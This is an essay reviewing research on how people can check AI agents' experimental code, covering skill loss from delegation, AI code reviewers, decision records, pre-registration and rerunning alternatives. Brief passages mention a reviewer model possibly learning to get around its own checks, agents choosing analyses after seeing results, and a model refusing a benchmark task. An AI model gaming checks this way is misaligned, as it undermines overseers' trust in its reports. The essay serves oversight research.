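Neither study isolates the effect of skill, since experienced developers may also review different code. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, teams searched published research for coding errors, and random assignment kept skill roughly equal across groups. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams*, reports that teams working without AI found 0.7 more major errors per team than teams with an AI assistant, and 1.1 more than teams that only gave an AI minimal guidance. The AI models were older,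 but the researchers in the AI-led teams were presumably as skilled as the others, and their skill helped little when they weren't working with the code themselves.

Expertise doesn't guarantee similar choices either. Huntington-Klein and Portner found no clear effect of researchers' backgrounds on their results, so a team can't assume that two well-qualified people would build an experiment the same way or object to the same choices in it.

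### Whether people who delegate can still check

Today's reviewers learned to spot bad choices partly by making some. If AI agents take over these choices, the next generation of reviewers may never learn, and current experts may get out of practice.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how using an AI assistant affects learning. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library none of them had used before, for writing programs that do several things at once. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Afterward, everyone took a quiz without AI on reading code that used Trio, finding errors in it, and explaining the ideas behind it.

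Developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. They didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. If so, reading an agent's code may maintain people's ability to follow code without teaching them to find errors in it.

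The effect seems to depend on how people use AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns:

| How developers used the AI | Developers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
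| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The two developers in the top row let the AI write the code and still understood it well, which is encouraging for delegation. The bottom row suggests that people who leave the checking to AI learn the least. But the groups are tiny, and developers chose how to work, so the more curious ones may have asked more questions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, points out that Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of the differences between these groups.

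Other experiments have had mixed results. Fan's 2026 review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, in which AI help reduced people's later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, those who had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

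In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practiced empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, one of the largest gains in the review. The people did the work and the AI checked it, which is the reverse of most plans for automated research.

Fan distinguishes forming a skill from using one. The experiments mostly concern people who are still learning, so they don't show that experts lose skills they already have. A statistician with 20 years of experience might still spot unclustered standard errors long after they stop writing regressions. But they would be less prepared for problems specific to a new method, which they would once have found while trying it out.

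Delegation can also leave an expert without an understanding of the particular program. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) use the term "cognitive debt" for the gradual loss of the understanding a team needs to evaluate and maintain its code. They argue that developers who accept an agent's changes without working out how they fit together miss the chance to build a theory of the program in Naur's sense. They designed a project diagram that updates as the agent works and tested it with 16 developers. Those with the diagram understood the project about as well overall as those with only a chat window, but better understood how its parts were related. The sample is too small to tell whether the diagram helps much.

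When an agent writes an experiment, there may be no person who has a theory of it. The original programmers in the compiler story could review other people's proposals in a moment because they had built the compiler. A research team whose agents have built everything from the start has no such person to ask, however skilled its members are.

### When the AI makes better choices than the expert

An AI agent may also know more about making a choice than the person who checks it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The model or person decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours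 of computing on one high-end chip.

The main measure is the "compute multiplier":

computing time the best expert needed to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needed to reach the same score

The multiplier is 2 if the best expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks and averaged a multiplier of 2.3 on the other seven, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At least two experts tried each task, and the comparison uses only the best expert's attempt, so the model beat a typical expert by an even larger margin. An attempt cost an average of $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

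This is strong evidence that the agent now makes better choices than the experts on tasks of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about whether the experts could have checked the agent's choices, because nobody asked them to. The experts and the models also worked from written reports and never saw the code, and the coding agent was told to send back any plan that left out important details. TasteVal therefore measures how well people and models plan experiments and learn from the results, but leaves out most of the small decisions that a reviewer would have to find in the code.

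An expert might check an implementation choice quite easily even if they couldn't have made it themselves. A chess player who would never have found a grandmaster's move can often see why it works after the next few moves. In TasteVal, scoring a result usually took less than ten minutes, so an expert who doubted an unusual mix of training data could look at the score it produced.

Most research doesn't come with such a score. Jaffe and Sherburn tried four of their tasks without telling the model how they would measure success, so it had to build its own tests. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts the model was compared with had known the measure. An older model, Opus 4.5, usually took its test data from its own training data, and the results often predicted the real score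 poorly. A reviewer with much less talent for planning experiments could object to that choice, because the danger of testing a model on data too similar to its training data is well known.

Experts also disagree more when there is no score to settle the question. Anthropic built a benchmark, TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and experienced researchers' opinions about which was better. Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of TASTE's creators distinguishes taste in easy-to-verify research from taste in hard-to-verify research. A model that beats experts at the first kind, as in TasteVal, might not beat them at the second.

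Even in TasteVal, where Claude Fable 5.1 did at least about as well overall as the best experts, the experts were better at telling real improvements from chance, which matters for checking. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the most successful people first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A person could therefore be worse than the model at choosing experiments and still catch it treating a lucky run as progress.

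However, neither side can skip the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models were about halfway in accuracy between guessing that the score wouldn't change and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. Jaffe and Sherburn gave this task only to models, so it is unclear how experts would do. But if the best available models often can't predict a choice's effect before anyone runs the experiment, a reviewer's difficulty in predicting it isn't just due to a lack of expertise.

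A reviewer who knows less than the agent also has to decide what to do when they disagree with it. Suppose an agent makes 100 choices, each with one right and one wrong option, and gets ten wrong. The reviewer independently decides what they would have done in each case, then compares their answers with the agent's.

| How often the reviewer would choose wrongly | Disagreements | Disagreements where the agent is wrong | Wrong choices left if the reviewer always gets their way | Wrong choices left if a rerun settles each disagreement |
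|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 9.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 18 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 25% | 30 | 7.5 | 25 | 2.5 |

A reviewer who would get 25% of the choices wrong does harm if they always overrule the agent, because the number of wrong choices rises from 10 to 25. But the reviewer is still useful for finding mistakes. On average, they disagree with the agent on 30 choices, including 7.5 of its ten errors. If the team reruns the experiment for each disagreement, only 2.5 errors are left, though three-quarters of the reruns confirm that the agent was right.

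The table understates the work of checking and overstates how many mistakes it catches. A reviewer who works out their own answer to all 100 choices has done much of the work of making them, so the check saves little time. A reviewer who learned from the same papers as the agent will also often make the same mistakes, and the check will miss these because the two answers agree.

To settle a disagreement, a rerun must also show which option is right. In TasteVal, the better option is the one that scores higher. In the deception experiment, no rerun can settle whether refusals should count as honest answers. The person who asked the question can decide that, even if the agent is far better than they are at designing experiments.

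## Ways of making the check cheaper

In the earlier estimate, checking the deception experiment took 340 minutes. Reading the code took 60 minutes, considering whether each of the 40 choices could have been different took 80, and thinking through and rerunning the eight flagged choices took 200. Most methods for speeding up the check shorten only one or two of these steps. For example, an AI reviewer can do much of the reading, but someone still has to judge its comments.

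### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer that comments on everything can take up more of people's time than it saves. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that OpenAI trained for its coding agent Codex. They wanted it to raise findings with a high value of:

(chance the finding is right × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

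Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with a 50% chance of identifying a bug that would waste two hours of the team's time saves an average of 60 − 5 − 5 = 50 minutes. A comment about a typo that would waste one minute of somebody's time loses four minutes overall, even if it is certain to be right.

Trębacz and colleagues aimed for high precision and accepted somewhat lower recall, because people stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. This trade-off suits bugs better than implementation choices, where most questions lead nowhere but a few can save a great deal of work. If one question in 20 reveals a choice that would have wasted 40 hours of the team's time, and the other 19 are false alarms, each question still saves about 105 minutes on average (120 − 5 − 9.5). Developers can adjust the balance between precision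 and recall with written instructions, and a research team would probably want more comments than a software team does, as long as people keep reading them.

The reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. That access should help it check choices spread over several files, such as the handling of refusals in the deception experiment.

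In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. If it left one comment on each Codex pull request it flagged, about 17 of every 100 Codex pull requests would have changed as a result. Most of the changes the reviewer prompted were probably improvements, but the figures don't show how many problems it missed.

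Trębacz and colleagues tested an AI code reviewer on known issues and varied how much computing it could use. With a small fraction of the computing used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious issues. This is direct evidence that checking can take less effort than making, at least when an AI does both. However, as the reviewer's computing was reduced, its recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

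The known issues came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments, which people had confirmed. The test therefore shows that a newer model can find issues an older one had found, but the test couldn't include choices that nobody had questioned.

AI reviewers can also read code that human reviewers of scientific papers rarely open. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. About three-quarters of the papers came with source code, and the median paper had 18 code files. Reading the code was among the AI reviewers' strengths that the scientists mentioned most often, appearing in 28 comments.

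One of the papers used neural networks to describe electrons in solids. An AI reviewer compared the paper's formulas with the code and found that the code could treat electrons of opposite spin either together or separately, but the paper didn't make clear which option the researchers had used. No other reviewer noticed this, and the scientist who rated the comment said they don't regularly check code because it would take too long. A person checking an agent's experiment also needs to find implementation choices that the write-up leaves unclear.

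Overall, the scientists rated 60% of the criticisms by the best AI reviewer, which used GPT-5.2, as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. But the human reviewers were more often factually right, at 92% compared with 86%. The scientists complained most often that AI reviewers objected to things that are normal in a field. They also complained that AI reviewers said something was missing when it was in the paper.

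A benchmark built from the same study suggests that AI reviewers miss more criticisms when the number of comments is strictly limited. GPT-5.4 raised 27% of the human criticisms that the scientists had rated highly when it could make at most five comments per paper, and 42% when it could make up to 15. Its precision stayed at about 95%.

### Working with an AI reviewer

An AI can do well as a reviewer without helping the person working with it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with their reviews than those who didn't. At the replication games, Brodeur and colleagues had teams search published research for errors and tested how the division of work affects what people find. Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. The AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and weren't allowed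 to look at the article, data or code themselves.

| | Without AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-assisted teams were about as good as the teams without AI at thinking of further tests, but found fewer than half as many major errors. Perhaps ChatGPT's suggestions took up time they would otherwise have spent reading the code. The AI-led teams didn't report significantly more false errors than the others, so their main problem was missing real ones.

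The games took place in 2024, and AI agents have since become far better at reproducing results. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex each worked on 54 papers three times. The code often needed repairs to run on a new computer. Claude made them every time without help, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks. Using agents could save a lot of money, since Brodeur and colleagues cite human reproduction costs of about $365 to $750 per study. But an agent that reruns a paper's code also reproduces any bad choices in it, so these results don't show whether newer agents would find more errors.

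### Errors that the maker and the reviewer share

An AI reviewer is least useful for mistakes that it would have made itself. Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model has learned to get around its own checks, and they are somewhat reassured that comments on AI-written and human-written code lead to changes at similar rates. But the reviewer doesn't comment on mistakes it fails to recognize, so these rates don't reflect mistakes that both the maker and the reviewer miss.

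Suppose an agent makes ten bad choices and an AI reviewer has an independent 70% chance of catching each one. It misses three on average, and a second reviewer of the same kind would reduce that to 0.9. But suppose four of the ten involve something this kind of reviewer never checks, such as who can read the file names. One reviewer then misses 5.8 on average and two miss about 4.5, and adding more copies can't bring the number below four.

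Using models from different companies may help less than hoped. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compared reviews by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When the researchers paired each criticism by one AI reviewer with each criticism of the same paper by another, about 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers.

Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews. The AI reviewers were limited to five points and averaged about four, while the human reviewers averaged about nine. Two points in common are 2 of 16 possible pairs when each reviewer makes four points, but 2 of 81 when each makes nine. Agreement on real problems is also harmless. The study doesn't measure how often AI reviewers miss the same problems, which is what matters here.

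Combining a person with an AI looks more promising than combining two AIs. A human criticism and an AI criticism made the same point in only about 5% of pairs, and about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human reviewer had raised. A safety researcher might think of the file names while the AI reads the 18 code files.

### Listing the choices

A reviewer can also check an experiment faster if the agent keeps a decision record as it works, noting each choice, the alternatives it considered and its reasons. If a complete record let the reviewer skip the code and read about each of the 40 choices in 30 seconds, reading and noticing would take 20 minutes instead of 140, and the whole check would take 220 minutes instead of 340.

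But the agent will leave out any choice it made without noticing, such as a file name. A separate model that reads the finished code might list such choices. ForkSCOPE, the software Balaji and colleagues used to count the choices in the soccer analyses, is based on this idea.

ForkSCOPE's viewer marks the lines of code that contain a decision and uses color to show which decisions are missing from the report. A reviewer can click on a decision to see the code and any sentence that describes it. The software also compares analyses to find alternatives. A language model classifies two actions as alternatives if one competent analyst couldn't do both in the same script. Removing outliers and controlling for age are separate choices because an analyst can do both, but keeping and dropping the same players are alternatives.

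Processing the 223 analyses cost $804 in model use, including $447 for extracting the decisions. Extraction therefore cost about $2 per analysis, the same as 72 seconds of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour, which is a bargain if the list of decisions is good.

However, the alternatives come from other analyses of the same question, so a team with a single experiment would get a list of its choices without alternatives, unless it had agents build the experiment many more times. The list also doesn't show which choices are acceptable; Balaji and colleagues leave that judgment to people. They haven't yet tested whether the viewer helps reviewers find bad choices or saves them time.

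Records can also spare the next reader from starting over. *ReproBridge* (2026) describes a way to save what someone learned while reproducing a machine-learning paper, including the decisions they had to work out. The next person gets a cleaned-up codebase, setup instructions, scripts to start the experiments, and a guide. The paper leaves for later work the question of how much effort it takes to build, check and maintain these materials.

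In *Review the Code, Not the Story*, Chen (2026) proposes a similar change to peer review. Authors would submit their code with a short list of claims, naming the script that supports each one. The journal or conference's AI system would run the scripts and report what the evidence supports. In Chen's example, the authors claim that a method for scheduling network traffic will work on real 5G networks, but no script tests this, so the system marks the claim as unsupported.

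One proposal, which nobody has tried yet, is to supply each claim with a script that supports it. For example, the claim that training reduced deception would come with a script that runs and prints a lower deception rate. This would save reviewers the work of finding the code behind each claim, but a script can support a claim and still contain a bad implementation choice.

### Questions that make people think

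People can read a list of choices and approve all of them without thinking. David Parnas and David Weiss addressed a similar problem in *Active Design Reviews* (1985). In the reviews they criticized, people received a large pile of design documents and could say as much or as little as they liked. Parnas and Weiss instead split the review into parts, chose reviewers with the right expertise for each, and had the designers write questions that reviewers could answer only by using the documents. For example, a reviewer might have to write a short program that uses the design, instead of confirming that the design is usable.

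In the deception experiment, a reviewer who is asked whether the handling of refusals is acceptable can just say yes. But if the question is what deception rate a model would get by refusing all 1,000 questions, they have to work out that the answer is zero, and will probably see the problem. Answering might take two minutes, but writing the question is harder, because whoever writes it must already suspect that refusals matter. Parnas and Weiss based their advice on experience with software for a US Navy aircraft, not on a controlled comparison.

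AI can now write such questions and ask them before any code exists. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming assistant that asks yes-or-no questions about a planned feature. For a system that manages papers submitted to a conference, it might ask whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. The programmer can read arguments for both answers and see the relevant code. Aporia saves each answer in an editable list called the Decision Bank and writes tests to check that the code follows that answer.

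Fourteen programmers did one 25-minute task with Aporia and one with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both tools used the same model. With Aporia, the programmers made about three times as many decisions, and nine of them said it had raised points they hadn't considered. They reported about the same mental effort with both tools.

Afterward, without access to the code, the programmers described how their feature worked. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code, versus 12.1% with Claude Code. For example, one programmer wrote that people unconnected to a paper could see nothing, but the code let them open the PDF.

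The study shows that people know more about what an agent built if they made more of the decisions, but not that their decisions were better than the agent's. The programmers left an average of 1.7 rules out of their descriptions with Aporia and 2.6 with Claude Code, a difference that could be due to chance. Aporia may therefore help people remember the choices they know about more than it helps them find the rest.

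Most of the programmers paid little attention to the tests, and one admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. Kasibatla and colleagues also warn that the model's questions may miss an important decision. If a model doesn't account for file names when it writes code, its questions may not cover them either.

Answering questions also takes time, so an agent should ask only when the answer is likely to matter. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that learns when to check with a developer. It considers factors such as the size of a change, how much other code the change could affect, and whether the developer approved similar changes before. In a small test with a simulated cautious developer, Hedwig asked about six of 11 changes, including all four that an AI judge thought needed a check. Claude Code, given the developer's preferences as written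 rules, asked about two of those four. But with a simulated developer who wanted few interruptions, Hedwig asked four questions that the judge considered unnecessary.

Learning from approvals could backfire in research. If a hurried reviewer approves ten experiments without noticing how the experiments handle refusals, the agent may learn that it doesn't need to ask about refusal handling. The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it needs checking, because an important change, such as a different file name, may be only a few characters long.

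### Leaving fewer choices open

If a team makes a choice once for all its experiments, it doesn't have to check that choice in each one. For example, it might write one program that loads the questions, handles refusals and scores the answers, and tell its agents to use it. Data cleaning is a good choice to handle this way, since the economists' DACA estimates were closest together when they all received the same cleaned data.

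Suppose a shared program settles 25 of the 40 choices in the deception experiment. The reviewer still needs an hour to read the rest, but considers only 15 choices and flags three:

60 + (15 × 2) + (3 × (10 + 15)) = 165 minutes

This saves 175 minutes per experiment. Carefully thinking through and testing all 25 shared choices first takes 625 minutes, at 25 minutes each, so the team recovers that time by the end of the fourth experiment.

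A bad choice in a shared program affects every experiment that uses it, and reviewers may trust the choice because everybody uses the program. A choice that suits one question can also be wrong for another. For example, counting refusals as honest answers makes sense if the team wants to know how often a model tells users something false, but not if it wants to know how honest the model is when it does answer.

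Researchers can also settle choices for a single study by registering a plan. They write down how they will collect and analyze the data, and deposit a dated copy in a public registry before they see the results. Some journals have reviewers assess the plan before the study begins. If the reviewers approve it, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results.

A registered plan makes choices easier to check, although it doesn't reduce how many someone has to make. Each choice in the plan becomes part of the specification, so a reviewer or an AI can look for places where the code departs from it. Reviewers who assess the plan also don't know which option will produce the result everyone hopes for, so they can't look harder for mistakes when a result is disappointing, as researchers tend to do with finished code.

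A plan covers only what its writers foresee, but a trial run can help. Brodeur and colleagues registered their analyses after a first replication event, which had also led them to change the materials they gave to teams. They list where they later departed from the plan and label the analyses they added as exploratory, so readers can tell, for example, that the finding about false errors came from an analysis outside the plan.

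AI agents make it easier to register a plan that was chosen after seeing the results. An agent with access to the data could try dozens of analyses in the hour before the team files its plan, then recommend the one that worked best. Registration would then offer little protection against picking an analysis for its result, so the team would have to keep the data from the agent until the plan is registered. The same problem arises in experiments on AI models, because an agent can often generate the data itself.

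### Building the experiment twice

Two agents that implement the same plan separately may make different choices where the plan leaves them open. A team can keep the agents from seeing each other's work and compare their results. If one agent finds that training reduced deception and the other finds no change, at least one choice or bug must explain the difference. The team can then swap the differing choices one at a time to find it.

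Having people do this would double the work, and the Institute for Replication's teams did it for only a minority of papers. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), an AI system wrote new code for a 1996 study by Bryson, and a human team did the same by hand in about 45 hours. Overall, the AI did about as well as the people. It came closer to the original on the main finding, but the people were slightly more accurate for some demographic variables.

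The human team found that the article left important details unclear, such as how to build its scale of racism. They noted that this tempts replicators to pick whatever option matches the published numbers. A second agent that knew the first agent's result could do the same, and the results would then agree because the second agent had chosen options to match. The team should therefore not tell the second agent the first agent's result until the second has finished.

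Agreement between agents is weaker evidence than it seems, even when they haven't copied each other. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 people independently wrote a program from the same specification. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Two copies of one AI model have more in common than two programmers do, and both might well call the file `scheming_test.py`. The method can point out choices on which the agents differ, but a reviewer still has to notice the ones on which they agree.

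### Running the alternatives

An agent can also list the choices in an experiment, suggest alternatives, rerun the experiment with each one, and report which ones change the conclusion. The reviewer then doesn't have to predict their effects from the code, which even experts often can't do.

Suppose an agent suggests two alternatives for each of the 40 choices in the deception experiment, which makes 80 runs. The reviewer spends one minute per choice deciding whether the alternatives are reasonable, then ten minutes on each of the three choices whose alternatives change the conclusion. That takes 70 minutes, compared with 340 for the original check, which included eight reruns. At $100 an hour, the reviewer's time costs about $117 instead of $567. The table adds the cost of the runs, but not the cost of having the agent list the alternatives and set up the runs.

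| Cost of one run | Original check, 8 reruns | Agent tests all 80 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | $567 | $118 |
| $1 | $575 | $197 |
| $6.25 | $617 | $617 |
| $50 | $967 | $4,117 |

Testing everything on the list is cheaper than narrowing it down first, as long as a run costs less than $6.25. A regression on survey data costs a few cents at most, and scoring saved answers again with a new prompt might cost a dollar or so. But if each run means training a model for $50, people should narrow down the list first.

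When runs take little time and compute, this method also finds more of the choices that matter, because the agent tests every choice on its list. The original reviewer flagged only eight and might have missed one of the three that mattered. But chance differences between runs create false alarms. If each of the 74 harmless alternatives has a 5% chance of seeming to change the conclusion, about four will, and the reviewer needs roughly another 40 minutes to examine them. Testing one alternative at a time also misses choices that matter only in combination.

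The calculation assumes that an agent can set up the runs without much help. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) reports three cases in which an AI agent rebuilt published experiments on a shared research network. Its authors estimate that this reduced researchers' effort by a factor of four to six, for about $34 in model use. In a genomics project, though, the agent could reproduce only the stages that ran through formal workflow software. The other stages relied on improvised scripts, and an expert had to explain how the computation fitted together. The authors think better-organized files would have helped more than a better model.

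Someone also has to decide which alternatives are reasonable, and the result of the check can depend entirely on that decision. In the earlier example, deceptive answers fell from 200 to 120 out of 1,000 questions, but the trained model also refused 400, so its deception rate was 12% of all questions but 20% of the questions it answered.

| How the analysis treats refusals | Before training | After training | Conclusion |
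|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as honest | 20% | 12% | Deception fell |
| Excludes them | 20% | 20% | No change |
| Counts them as deceptive | 20% | 52% | Deception rose |

An agent can produce all three rows quickly. Hardly anyone would call a refusal a lie, so a reviewer can delete the third row, but they could reasonably keep either of the others. If they keep both, the conclusion depends on which one is used, whereas the result looks robust if they think only the first makes sense.

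The AI auditor in the study by Bertran and colleagues had the same difficulty. It passed analyses with opposite conclusions because each was defensible on its own. Balaji and colleagues cite Del Giudice and Gangestad's criticism that most studies of this kind don't justify the alternatives they include. An agent can make any result look fragile by suggesting many poor alternatives, or robust by suggesting only minor variations.

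Reviewers may also be tempted to judge an alternative by its result, so ForkSCOPE's viewer shows how much a choice contributes to differences in results but not the direction of each option's effect. A team could guard against the same bias by having the person who asked the question mark the reasonable alternatives before the agent runs any. In the deception experiment, that person would have to decide what a refusal means before learning that excluding refusals makes the improvement disappear.
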